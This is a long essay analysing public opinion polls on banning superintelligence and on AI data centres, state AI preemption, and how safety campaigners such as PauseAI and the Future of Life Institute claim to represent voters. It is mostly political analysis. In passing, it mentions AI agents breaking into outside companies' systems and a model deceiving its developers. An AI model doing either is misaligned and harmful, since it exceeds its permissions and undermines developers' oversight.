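On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced a much stricter bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence. Later that month, Wu (2026) reported in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* that progressives in Congress treated the bill as a top priority, including for possible Democratic presidential candidates.

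The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal agency had clear rules and a process for reviewing models. People who broke the law could spend up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty".

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, defines superintelligence as any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition also covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The announcement from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, refers instead to systems that "surpass human intelligence". The difference matters because the new agency would supervise the destruction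 of any superintelligence, and some existing models arguably already match people at a broad range of tasks.

Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the proposal and published the results on 9 September, before Sanders and Casar introduced the bill. Common Dreams, a progressive news outlet, reports that 68% supported it and 25% opposed it. Support was 72% among Democrats, 70% among independents and third-party voters, and 63% among Republicans.

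Common Dreams paraphrases the question instead of quoting it, and doesn't say who paid for the poll. It says the poll asked about a proposal to pause advanced AI development temporarily and prohibit superintelligent programs permanently. It doesn't say whether respondents heard any arguments against the proposal, how the pollster defined superintelligence or whether the question mentioned prison. It also doesn't say whether respondents were told that Sanders was behind the bill, which would probably have put off some Republicans. The 68% is good evidence that the general idea is popular, but weaker evidence of support for the bill as written.

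### Why 21% became 68%

The September poll didn't offer mandatory standards as an alternative to the bill, so it is misleading to compare its result with June's and conclude that support for a ban more than tripled. Respondents who disliked the bill could only oppose it, which in practice meant leaving things as they were. The closest comparison from June is the choice between a ban and no regulation, where 63% preferred the ban.

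| Pollster | What the ban covered | How long it would last | The alternative | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June | Building systems more powerful than existing ones | Until research proves them safe | No regulation | 63% |
| AI Policy Institute, June | Building systems more powerful than existing ones | Until research proves them safe | Mandatory standards | 21% |
| Data for Progress, September | Superintelligence, with a pause on advanced AI | Permanently for superintelligence, temporarily for the rest | Opposing the proposal | 68% |

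Support for a ban was 63% in June and 68% in September, but chance alone could account for most or all of that difference. Opposition was also higher in September (25% instead of 17%), so the ban's lead was slightly smaller, at 43 points instead of 46. The share who gave no opinion fell from about a fifth to 7%. These figures don't show that voters had become keener on a ban, even though AI agents had broken into outside companies' systems over the summer.

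Changing the alternative moved support for the June ban by 42 points, so the alternative on offer could account for about nine-tenths of the 47-point gap between 21% and 68%. This estimate is rough because the two policies also differ. A permanent ban is harsher than a temporary one, which might lower support, but fewer people may object to banning superintelligence than to stopping every improvement.

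The bill also appeals to people who want standards. In June, respondents had to choose between standards and a ban, whereas the bill would pause development until an agency had written standards and could enforce them. Many of the 66% who preferred standards could have supported the bill for that reason, despite disliking its permanent ban. Others may have wanted the permanent ban and cared little about the agency. Because the question combined the two, the 68% doesn't show how many people supported each part.

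Some people who backed the Sanders and Casar bill may not have wanted a permanent ban. In the October 2025 poll, about half of those who opposed building superhuman AI now would have allowed it once there was confirmation that people could control it. Many people with that view may have backed the bill because it was closer to what they wanted than doing nothing. They might well have preferred a ban that ended when scientists could show that superintelligence was controllable, had Data for Progress offered one.

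Other polls from 2026 used different wording. In late October, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that over half of American voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. In June, Verasight gave 1,000 adults a list of policies (*Americans want policymakers to focus on AI*, 2026), and only 17.7% chose banning the *use* of AI, which would go much further than either bill or pause. Only 8.7% chose doing nothing. The most popular policy, chosen by 39.9%, was taxing AI companies and data centres and paying the money out to all Americans. A campaigner could find a poll to support either "most people want a ban" or "few people want a ban" by leaving out what the ban was on.

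### Whose programme has a majority

Supporters of mandatory standards have the best evidence that they speak for most voters. A majority of likely voters, including most Republicans, preferred standards to either a temporary ban on more powerful AI or no regulation. But supporters shouldn't say that voters rejected ever stopping, because 82% wanted companies to hold off on smarter-than-human AI until they had shown they could control it. A fair description of the majority's position would include both the standards and that limit.

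PauseAI and others who want an immediate halt can say that most voters would choose a temporary ban over no regulation, which is a useful argument if Congress refuses to pass standards. But if they tell a legislator only that 63% want a ban, they leave out most respondents' first choice and present their own instead.

Groups that want to prohibit superintelligence, such as ControlAI, can fairly cite the 82% as evidence of support for a prohibition that lasts until companies demonstrate control, if they quote the statement and admit that it was one-sided. They can cite the September poll as evidence of support for a pause combined with a ban on superintelligence over the status quo. Neither result shows that most voters want a permanent ban for its own sake or would choose one over enforceable standards.

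Unlike the campaigners, Sanders and Casar were elected and can be voted out, though only by voters in Vermont and in Casar's Texas district. When they appeal to the whole country, they depend on polls as much as anyone else. Digital Today reported that in May Sanders cited a survey in which 97% of Americans said AI safety regulation was needed. He had been promoting a moratorium on data centres since March. People who want regulation can still disagree about a moratorium, so the survey doesn't show whether he speaks for them on that. When he announced the superintelligence bill, he said that the American people and people throughout the world "must determine that future". If Congress gave Americans the choice that the AI Policy Institute offered in June, most would probably choose standards.

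## State AI laws and data centres: one majority with different reasons

Most of the evidence for a worried majority comes from surveys, but opposition to the AI industry has also become visible elsewhere. In July 2025 the US Senate rejected a plan to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws. By 2026 residents in many parts of the country were opposing the data centres that AI companies need. AI safety activists can point to both as signs that the public is on their side, but so can several other groups with different aims.

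### The 99 to 1 vote

Republicans had put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into President Trump's tax and spending bill. States that kept enforcing such laws would have risked losing federal money for broadband and AI infrastructure, according to Nextgov's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) calls the moratorium the top priority of large technology companies, including Microsoft and Meta. Supporters said companies needed relief from a patchwork of more than 1,000 state laws related to AI, as Adam Thierer argues in R Street Institute's *AI moratorium removed from ‘Big, Beautiful Bill’ in 99-1 Senate vote*.

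Early on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina opposed. That margin exaggerates how much the senators agreed. According to Tech Policy Press' *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*, Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, had been working with Ted Cruz on a shorter version with softer wording, but backed out the night before the vote. Cruz had championed the moratorium, but MeriTalk's *Senate Overwhelmingly Strikes AI Regulation Moratorium From Bill* reports that he voted to strike it too, presumably because he had already lost.

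The senators who led the fight against the moratorium wanted to protect different things. Blackburn said it could let technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Scraps AI Moratorium* (2025) quotes Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, defending state consumer protection laws, including those against robocalls and deepfakes. Ed Markey, another Democrat, spoke of children, local communities and "Big Tech billionaires". People who feared a catastrophe had a different reason to oppose the moratorium, since states might pass safety laws that Congress wouldn't. California passed one that September, requiring developers of the most advanced models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks.

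They also disagreed about what should happen next. Blackburn objected to blocking state laws before Congress had passed federal laws to override them, such as the Kids Online Safety Act. She opposed this case of preemption (federal law overriding state law), but not preemption in general. Voters were split in much the same way a year later. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute found that 16% would bar states from regulating AI, 50% would let states act until Congress passed a law, and 20% would let them set their own rules indefinitely. A campaigner can truthfully say that 70% want states to keep some authority, but most of that 70% would get the arrangement they chose even if Congress replaced every state law with one weak national law.

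Polls from 2025 also found opposition to preemption, though groups that opposed preemption paid for them. Public Citizen's *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026), a memo from a consumer advocacy group, lists two. In May, an Echelon Insights poll for Common Sense Media, a child safety group, found that nearly three in five likely voters opposed the moratorium. When asked about state laws protecting children's safety and privacy online, 81% said Congress shouldn't ban them. In November, a YouGov poll for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, found that 57% opposed a second attempt at preemption, through a defence bill, and 19% supported it. Among Trump voters, 43% opposed it and 25% supported it, so about a third took no side.

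Safety activists seem to have had little influence on the Senate result. Leicht, in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, credits Blackburn and the broadcaster Steve Bannon with bringing popular opposition into the Senate, and says PauseAI's part "paled dramatically" beside Bannon's. He was arguing against building a popular safety movement, so he had some reason to play PauseAI down, and his remark doesn't cover safety groups that lobby in private. But his account fits the reasons that Blackburn, Cantwell and Markey gave. He also thinks the opposition worked because senators believed it was genuine, and argues that they would have taken the phone calls less seriously if they could have traced them to a funded campaign.

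### Seven in ten against a data centre

In March 2026 Gallup asked Americans for the first time about AI data centres in their own area. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, which Gallup published in May, reports that 71% were opposed. Strong opponents made up 48% of all adults, and strong supporters only 7%. Fewer people (53%) opposed having a nuclear power plant nearby, and that figure has never passed 63% since Gallup began asking in 2001. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* surveyed more than 3,200 adults and found that 65% opposed a local data centre.

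This opposition has an intensity that worry about AI in general mostly lacks. Jacobin's *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* (2026) describes residents packing a recreation centre in El Paso, Texas, and conservative farmers blocking a project in Howell Township, Michigan. Spotlight PA (2026) reports that in June 2026 voters in Monterey Park, California, approved a permanent ban on data centres. A politician who defends that ban has stronger authority than any poll could give, because the people it affects voted on the policy itself.

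Opponents of data centres don't always win. Officials in Saline Township, Michigan, which has about 3,000 people, voted to reject a data centre for OpenAI and Oracle. The developers sued, and the township settled and let the project go ahead. Schneier on Security's *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (2026) describes this case and suggests that opponents do best against speculative projects that might never have been built anyway.

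In April, Gallup asked opponents to explain why in their own words. Half mentioned the resources that data centres use, with 18% naming water and 18% naming energy. Another 16% mentioned pollution, including noise. About one in five mentioned traffic, land and the quality of local life, and a similar share mentioned costs such as higher utility bills. Most of the remaining answers were concerns about AI itself. A safety campaigner who cites the 71% as opposition to AI is therefore mostly counting people who gave other reasons.

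But people may have motives they don't mention. Even among adults who weren't worried about the environment, 52% opposed a local data centre. Alex Beauchamp of the advocacy group Food and Water Watch told Spotlight PA that many people know the heads of technology companies by name and see them as "actual villains". A resident who dislikes Mark Zuckerberg may still talk about water at a zoning meeting, because a zoning board can act on concerns about water.

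The same Gallup answers count against a theory popular with the industry's allies, that safety groups and their donors are to blame for negative feelings about AI. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, calls them a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of the groups, told Fortune (2025) that their network is "a top down one" rather than a grassroots movement. She may be right about the network, but if it had caused the hostility to data centres, more opponents would presumably have mentioned rogue AI to Gallup.

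### What people would put in its place

In a hypothetical town of 100 adults, a company wants to build a data centre. Thirty-five people object to the water it would use, 25 worry about their electricity bills and 20 don't trust AI. The other 20 want the jobs, so the plan loses by 80 to 20. When the company offers to recycle its cooling water, opposition falls to 45. When it also offers to build its own power plant, only the 20 who distrust AI still object. All 80 objectors were sincere, but they never agreed on what would satisfy them.

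The AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll shows something similar on a national scale. It gave likely voters a choice between banning local data centres and allowing them with no AI-specific rules, and 57% chose the ban. When the alternative was a data centre with AI guardrails, support for a ban with identical wording fell to 38%, and 47% chose to allow the data centre. At least a third of those who had picked the ban gave it up. (The ban on more powerful AI in the same poll lost support in much the same way.)

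The result is odd because the guardrails did not address the complaints that Gallup heard, such as water use and noise. The institute described the guardrails as safety and security standards, transparency rules, protection against extreme risks, and help for workers such as retraining. Some respondents may have cared more about AI than Gallup's open question suggested. Others probably assumed that a data centre with "guardrails" would be well run in every respect, or liked the sound of a compromise. A pollster could test these explanations by offering half the sample AI guardrails and the other half limits on water and electricity use. If AI guardrails reduced support for a ban more than the limits did, safety groups would have a much better claim to speak for these voters.

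The institute reasonably concludes that voters most clearly oppose data centres without rules. But it overstates support by saying that 72% of Democrats and 76% of Republicans "accept" a local data centre with guardrails. Those figures appear to come from a question that asked respondents to choose between a regulated data centre and an unregulated one, with no option to refuse both. When respondents could refuse, fewer than half accepted.

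Campaigners are just as divided about what should replace the building boom. Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national pause on new data centres in the spring of 2026, and legislators in at least twelve states introduced moratoria. Maine's passed both chambers, but the governor vetoed it. In April, the socialist magazine Jacobin published an article in favour of a moratorium. *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026), which Jacobin published the same month, calls blocking data centres a tempting shortcut and argues for democratic oversight of AI instead.

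A safety activist who wants a halt has yet another aim, which is to reduce computing power for advanced AI everywhere. Moving a data centre forty miles away solves the problem for a resident worried about her well, but it may do nothing for the activist. In *NIMBYism as an AI Governance Tool*, a discussion on a forum popular with safety advocates, one commenter dismisses slowing AI through local planning fights, arguing that companies want data centres badly enough to pay whatever it costs.

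### The worries that rank highest

AP-NORC's poll of 2,140 adults, from late September 2026, covers a wider range of worries. Roughly 8 in 10 adults thought it highly important to protect American workers, and about as many said the same of keeping AI under human control, according to Fortune's copy of the AP story. Most also rated economic growth and limiting environmental harm as highly important. About half said so of innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. Labow notes that Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers on control and workers but disagreed about the environment and competition.

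Human control and jobs are tied at the top. That is good news for safety activists, but respondents may mean different things by "human control". One may picture a superintelligence that nobody can switch off, and another a hospital where software decides who gets treated. Both would call control extremely important, but only the first shares the activists' main fear. This helps explain why existential risk can come last in research on the public's concerns while control ties for first here.

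The poll also found that 39% of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well, a larger share than trusted either party. Many people who want something done about AI have no politician they would choose to do it, which gives an unelected spokesperson an obvious opportunity.

### Rival portraits of the same people

Public Citizen's memo of April 2026 collects dozens of polls and concludes that voters of both parties strongly want a crackdown on Big Tech. The list includes the Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll on superintelligence and several polls by the AI Policy Institute. Safety groups commissioned those polls to show that people want powerful AI under control, but Public Citizen uses the same answers as evidence of support for controlling powerful companies.

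The memo has plenty of evidence that people distrust the companies. In one 2023 poll, 82% didn't trust technology executives to regulate themselves. But "crackdown" is Public Citizen's word. The respondents asked for safety tests, warnings for children, labels on fake political advertisements and payment for creators. Only one result, from 2021, concerns the size of technology companies. The memo's evidence also doesn't support its opening claim that voters "overwhelmingly oppose AI's development and deployment". In an Ipsos poll it cites, 66% wanted AI development to slow down, but 76% also thought people needed to keep up with it.

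The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) has a similar weakness because it combined several concerns in one option. In February the institute asked 1,004 likely voters to choose between two visions of AI. One combined human control with limits on concentrated power, protection for children, privacy rights and legal liability. The other offered fast progress and few rules. Voters preferred the first by 80% to 10%, which the institute called "a clear public mandate". But people who were only worried about children confiding in chatbots would have picked the first vision, and so would people worried about superintelligence.

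Separate questions are more useful. In the same poll, 69% agreed with prohibiting superintelligence until scientists say it is safe and the public supports it, while 9% disagreed. The same share, 69%, wanted to prevent AI monopolies, so the safety groups' cause and Public Citizen's were equally popular. Slightly more people, 77%, agreed that companies must not exploit children through emotional attachment to AI.

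A third account, in Jacobin, describes the data-centre fights as the beginnings of a working-class coalition against technology billionaires. The conservative farmers of Howell Township might not see themselves as part of that coalition.

| Claimant | What the majority supposedly wants | Evidence for this | What the portrait leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Citizen | A crackdown on Big Tech | Most people distrust AI companies and want binding rules | Most of the polls asked about rules for AI, not about the power of companies |
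| Future of Life Institute | Human control, and no superintelligence until it is safe | 77% chose human control and 69% backed the prohibition | Many people care at least as much about jobs or children |
| Jacobin | A movement against technology billionaires | Local opposition to data centres crosses party lines | Most opponents talk about water, energy and local life |

The claimants describe the same public in different ways or, in Saward's terms, make different objects from the same referent. None of these descriptions is invented, but a legislator would write a different law depending on which one they accepted.

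### A coalition with 33 principles

The groups that claim to speak for the majority often cooperate. Public Citizen, unions and religious groups joined the safety groups in endorsing *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*. Nguyen (2026), in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*, traces the declaration to a meeting in January 2026, when the Future of Life Institute brought about 90 political, religious and community leaders to a hotel in New Orleans without telling them who else was coming. The institute deliberately invited nobody from the AI industry. Of those present, 94% approved even the least popular of the principles.

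The institute had considerable influence over the result. Max Tegmark, one of its founders, invited the participants Nguyen spoke to, and the meeting's agenda, the Future of Life Institute's *Keep The Future Human*, states that the institute wrote the preamble. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, couldn't attend but also helped with the drafting. She told Nguyen that her union and the institute had been on "parallel tracks" without knowing it.

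Emilia Javorsky of the institute said afterwards that people in a room may think something is representative, but "you have to actually validate those with real people". The February poll was meant to do that. She is right to want this check, but voters could only react to principles that others had already written, and people agree easily with principles.

A coalition gives its partners a protection that the 69% in the poll don't have. If the Future of Life Institute used the teachers' union's name to sell a deal that teachers hated, Weingarten could tell the press that the union was withdrawing its name, which would hurt the institute. But this protects only the partners, not everyone they are supposed to represent.

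The Declaration's breadth also lets each partner, or the institute itself, choose what to emphasise. Prohibiting superintelligence is one of its 33 principles. At the launch, Anthony Aguirre described a growing movement of "ordinary Americans" and talked about harm to children, lost jobs and power in the hands of "a handful of billionaires", but didn't mention extinction (Hardin, 2026, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*).

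### Advice to lead with jobs and children

Some safety strategists recommend this emphasis. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that talk of extinction doesn't move the public because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to care about a danger unlike anything they have experienced. Two of the paper's four authors work at the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists focused on AI safety.

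To see what might work better, they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. There were three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions. Every question showed four messages and asked which was the most compelling and which the least. In its simplest form, a message's score in such a test is

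(*B* − *W*) / *N*

where *B* is how often people chose it as the best, *W* how often they chose it as the worst, and *N* how often they saw it. Jobs came first, followed by children. Existential risk came last overall, although it ranked fourth among 18- to 24-year-olds.

This method is good at ranking messages but can't show how well any of them work. Every question produces one best and one worst answer, so the scores average around zero whether all 18 messages are excellent or useless. Choosing a message in a survey is also much easier than writing to a senator. In the researchers' focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected them with political action, often thinking it was up to them to retrain. The most popular message may therefore produce fewer phone calls than the test suggests.

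Not everyone in the movement takes this advice. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) describes Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the safety nonprofit Palisade Research and practises on strangers in bars and airports by telling them, "I think we might all die". He finds that they want to hear more. Other advocates pay popular video creators. Hank Green made a sponsored video with ControlAI for his science channel, though he says he leans towards thinking it's "silly" to believe AI would kill us.

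### Listening or borrowing

One argument for calling this listening is that a spokesperson should respond to the people they represent. A campaigner who learns that people worry about their jobs and then talks about jobs is doing that, and it would be stranger to keep lecturing them about extinction. People can also support the same law for different reasons without anyone being dishonest. A rule that makes companies test a chatbot before release could protect a lonely teenager and also catch a model that deceives its developers.

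Some safety groups have backed their allies' remedies as well as their slogans. In May 2026 the Future of Life Institute signed a union-led letter asking Congress to put workers at the centre of AI legislation (Economic Policy Institute, *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers*, 2026). Signing a letter takes little effort, but a group that only wanted to use workers' fears would not have needed to support their demands.

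The strategists' own words are some evidence for calling it borrowing. Trippenbach and colleagues want to mobilise people around everyday concerns because this can create "policy demand" for structural measures against AI risks. They present concerns about jobs and children mainly as a way to build that demand. If a school banned chatbots and this satisfied every worried parent, the risks that concern the strategists would remain.

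The difference matters most when somebody offers a deal. Suppose a conservation group wants to save a wood because of its bats. The neighbours don't care about bats but hate the prospect of traffic from a planned housing estate, so the group campaigns about traffic and 400 of them sign its petition. The developer then offers to build a new road that would fix the traffic but run through the wood. The neighbours would gladly accept. If the group refuses in their name, it has used their worry for its own purposes, even though everything in its leaflets was true.

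A safety group could easily face the same choice. Congress might propose a deal that combines generous support for workers who lose their jobs to AI with a provision overriding state laws on catastrophic risk. Many truck drivers would accept that deal, but a group founded to prevent extinction would almost certainly refuse it.

The public worries that safety activists adopt can also be mistaken. Andy Masley, a blogger sympathetic to AI safety, thinks that misleading statistics drive much of the data-centre backlash, and that safety advocates shouldn't repeat them even if the backlash slows AI. A campaigner who spoke for a family worried about its water would tell them if the figure that frightened them was wrong, even if their fear helped the campaign.

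### What campaigners should disclose

Humans First, which holds town halls about AI, shows how hard it can be for people to know whom they are joining. At a meeting in Manhattan in 2026, a reporter for Spitfire News met a student afraid that entry-level jobs would disappear and a therapist whose patients were taking their problems to chatbots. The group calls itself grassroots. When the reporter asked where its money came from, an organiser said that the Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 extinction statement, had incubated it, though it has since become independent. The organisers suggested from the stage that AI might kill everyone, so they hadn't hidden their beliefs, but the student would probably have learned about the group's origins only by asking.

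Nearly everyone in the room raised a hand when asked if they were worried about mass surveillance. Humans First also supports a Florida bill that would require a parent's permission for children to have accounts with companion chatbots. Critics say such laws force adults to hand over identity documents to prove their age, which creates the kind of database the audience feared.

Election spending is more opaque. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) covers the fundraising of a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety. The group's allied committees include Jobs and Democracy PAC, which supports Democrats, and Defending Our Values PAC, which supports Republicans. Voters couldn't tell from either name that the money is connected to AI. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* criticises the nonprofit for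 passing at least $5.5 million to such committees without revealing the donors, while demanding transparency from AI companies.

Naming the donors would help but wouldn't be enough, because the neighbours in the example needed to know about the bats more than about who paid for the leaflets. A campaign that leads with jobs or children should also tell people what outcome it most wants, and what it would do if a legislator offered to fix their problem but not the campaign's. *Announcing Humans in Control*, the launch post of another grassroots group, does the first of these by listing employment, data centres and child safety among the group's concerns, alongside catastrophic risk and the possible loss of human control over future systems.

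A campaign could test how much this matters by showing a petition about children and chatbots to two similar groups of people, and telling only one group that the campaign's main aim is to prevent human extinction. If just as many people in that group sign, the aim evidently doesn't put them off, and the charge that the campaign borrows support from people with other concerns is much weaker. If only half as many sign, the campaign has been counting as supporters people who wouldn't sign if they knew its main aim.

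## PauseAI: speaking for a constituency that is still being built

PauseAI's main demand is in its name. Joep Meindertsma founded the group in Utrecht, the Netherlands, in May 2023, and only a handful of people took part in its first protest, outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. Goldman reports in *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) that an open letter from the Future of Life Institute inspired the name, and that the institute is now the group's largest single funder.

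By the summer of 2026, around 200 people were applying to volunteer with PauseAI each month. The group had run on less than $600,000 since 2023, according to a fundraising post by da Rui and PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes. Divided evenly among its 15 or so countries, that is about $13,000 each per year. PauseAI expected its money to run out in October 2026, though Fournes later reported a donation that should keep it going for two more months.

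In its federation charter, PauseAI (2026) calls for a pause on developing the most powerful AI systems until binding international safety standards are in place. Da Rui and Fournes describe a stricter aim, that nobody should build superintelligent systems until people know how to keep them safe and under control. Governments could agree on standards long before anyone knew how to do this. A supporter who had read only the charter might then think the campaign had won, while its leaders kept campaigning. The charter's wording is also closer to what American voters chose in June 2026, when most preferred mandatory standards to a ban.

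### Who decides

PauseAI is a Dutch foundation, and its *Legal Information* names three unpaid board members who manage its funds. Such foundations have no members. An organiser who suggested setting up a foundation, in a discussion called *Legal entitiy / entities for PauseAI*, noted that the main alternative, an association, would have involved membership. The table draws on the charter, the fundraising post and PauseAI's description of its own structure.

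| Decision | Who makes it | What volunteers can do |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy and spending | Three paid directors, with the board approving the strategy and annual budget | Advise, if they receive an invitation to the Advisory Council |
| Campaign themes | The directors, after consulting the heads of chapters | Adapt the campaign to their own country |
| Whether a new local group may join | The head of the national chapter, or the organising director | Apply |
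| Who may use the name | The global organisation, which can withdraw a chapter's licence | Leave and campaign under another name |

Members of the Advisory Council can argue against a decision but must respect it once the directors have made it. PauseAI doesn't describe any vote that would let volunteers replace the chief executive or change the demand. Its chapters often have their own legal entities, and some may give people more say. PauseAI France, for example, has more than 100 paying members.

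Until the end of 2025, about 20 people shaped the group's direction, and different ones came to each meeting. The three directors now in charge can presumably act faster, and many respected charities work this way. Volunteers can also quit, which would hurt the group because it depends on their unpaid work.

Holly Elmore leads the separate PauseAI US from Berkeley, California. By September 2026 PauseAI had publicly withdrawn its endorsement of PauseAI US's leadership. Commenters on the announcement, *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*, quote PauseAI as endorsing criticism of harmful actions but condemning attacks on character. Several found this distinction hard to defend, since actions are good evidence of character.

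The split highlights a difficulty with PauseAI's use of polls. Many of the polls it cites are American, but the other chapters on its list are in countries such as France, Germany, Nigeria and Australia, so the majority it points to and the constituency it is building are largely different people. Da Rui and Fournes reasonably argue that a treaty needs public pressure in many countries, but organised voters in France can't show an American senator what her own voters will do.

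### Holding a view and being organised around it

PauseAI's *Polls and surveys* cites a study by the Sentience Institute, a research group, in which 69.1% of Americans supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development and 62.9% supported banning AI smarter than humans. Yet PauseAI asks for funding on the grounds that no political constituency cares about existential risk. It seems odd for PauseAI to tell the public that most people agree with it while telling donors that nobody has organised those people.

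Both can be true, because da Rui and Fournes use "constituency" to mean a bloc of voters whom politicians can see and count. The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why a large group who agree may never become one. Suppose a million people would each gain £20 from a stricter AI law, and three companies would each lose £3 million. The public has more at stake, £20 million against the companies' £9 million. But if one person's letter raises the chance of the law by one in a million, writing it is worth a small fraction of a penny, less than the price of a stamp. A company that can cut the chance of the law by ten percentage points gains £300,000 on average, so it hires a lobbyist. The legislator hears from the companies and assumes nobody else cares.

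An Australian PauseAI volunteer, commenting on the fundraising post, describes a first meeting with a politician's staff, who said that no constituent had ever raised AI with them. He left confused, because he had seen surveys in which four-fifths of people were concerned about AI. At PauseAI's conference in Brussels in February 2026, Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with the group's position but asked for more public support.

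Indifference would produce the same silence, though. Da Rui and Fournes cite Doug McAdam's study of Freedom Summer, the 1964 campaign to register Black voters in Mississippi. McAdam compared applicants who took part with those who withdrew, and found that social ties and experience of organising distinguished the two groups better than strength of conviction did. This suggests that committed people may stay at home because they know nobody who is going. But everyone in the study had applied to join a dangerous campaign, so the study is weak evidence about people who tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast.

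Olson's argument also can't explain why so few people rank AI first in polls, since answering a pollster takes almost no effort and doesn't require an organisation. When Puck offered voters a list of issues, only 1% said AI mattered most to them. The most likely explanation is that most people hold the view, but few have organised around it and few feel strongly enough to try. PauseAI's two statements are therefore compatible, but the group has to make people who already agree care more, as well as give them meeting rooms and mailing lists.

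Fournes sometimes writes as if this work were done. He has said a survey of French people shows that "the latent constituency is already here". In September 2026, amid a burst of protests, he suggested telling American policymakers that "the people really want" Donald Trump to negotiate a pause treaty with Xi Jinping. Polls show that many Americans would accept a pause, at least if the alternative were no regulation, but not that the public wants that particular treaty.

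A commenter involved in the French survey noticed that people agreed with slowing or pausing AI but didn't seem to want to associate with PauseAI, whose statement had attracted far less support than a similar one from the Future of Life Institute. Fournes blamed PauseAI's lack of reach, since the institute had spent $17 million in 2024. He may well be right, and a pollster could check by showing the same statement to two groups, one under each organisation's name.

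### What would make a constituency real

Disch's theory that representatives help create the groups they speak for would allow PauseAI to build its own constituency, but it would be a poor theory if it also excused claiming to speak for a group that doesn't exist.

Imagine that a council plans to close a library. One organiser holds meetings until the residents form a committee, which then accepts shorter opening hours against her advice. Another prints 500 postcards and asks shoppers outside the supermarket to sign them. Both have changed what the council hears, and every signature may be sincere. But only the first organiser has formed a constituency, because the residents can now act without her and even against her wishes. The second has created the appearance of one, which lasts only as long as he keeps supplying postcards.

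Da Rui and Fournes argue that letters impress politicians because the writers took time to work out whom to contact and what to say. PauseAI has also introduced Activoice, a tool that lets people send a personalised email to their representatives in under a minute. The French chapter estimates that its supporters sent over 1,000 emails this way during a campaign about jobs. The senders agreed with the message, but by the group's own reasoning, a one-minute email is weaker evidence of how they will vote than a letter that took an evening. PauseAI could publish how many of them later came to a meeting.

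A real constituency should include people who can dissent, and there is some evidence of this in PauseAI. When a volunteer proposed guidelines for ethical investment in AI companies, a representative of another chapter quickly warned that companies could use them for a version of greenwashing. Supporters also correct the leaders in public. Da Rui and Fournes say that at an assembly after the group's London march in February 2026, people who had come because of AI's present harms "converged on the pause ask of their own accord". Someone who was there replied that nobody had converged on anything. According to this attendee, tables of about eight people had listed their worries, and the organisers had agreed on the demand for a pause before the march. This is one person's memory, but it is specific. If the attendee is right, PauseAI told donors that the public had reached a conclusion that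 was the organisers' starting point.

These critics can speak, but they can't outvote anyone. A ballot of volunteers on a major decision, with the result published even if the directors lost, would be much stronger evidence that the constituency forms its own views independently of the directors.

Outsiders should also be able to see who pays. PauseAI has been open about its total budget and its financial trouble, and it promised to publish its first annual report by mid-2026. Its largest funder is more of a problem, because the Future of Life Institute campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence and commissions polls about it. A legislator who hears from both should not count them as two independent signs of public feeling. One commenter on the break with PauseAI US claims that another large funder had refused to fund PauseAI, and guesses that fear of upsetting donors shaped the announcement.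 A group with only a few months' money left will easily attract such suspicion, even without proof. Subscriptions from ordinary supporters would help, and the French chapter, which da Rui and Fournes call self-sustaining, is the best example so far.

Local groups could also set their own aims. PauseAI's chapters choose many of their own tactics. The German chapter wrote a public statement on "red lines" for AI that 152 professors signed, and the French one asked candidates in municipal elections for safety pledges. But chapters can't contradict the central message, and the global organisation plans to control the web domains and social media accounts they rely on. At the end of 2025 PauseAI described national groups as responsible for national strategy, but it now describes them as adapting a global one. This may be only a change of wording, but it fits the wider move towards central control.

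Pull The Plug, a British campaign group, says in its *About Us* that it wants the government to fund citizens' assemblies on AI, in which ordinary people hear from experts and make binding decisions. An assembly might reject a pause, and the group would have to accept that. PauseAI, by contrast, asks people to join a campaign whose conclusion is already fixed. Its supporters may be just as sincere, but their numbers show only how many people accept that conclusion, not what they would have proposed themselves.

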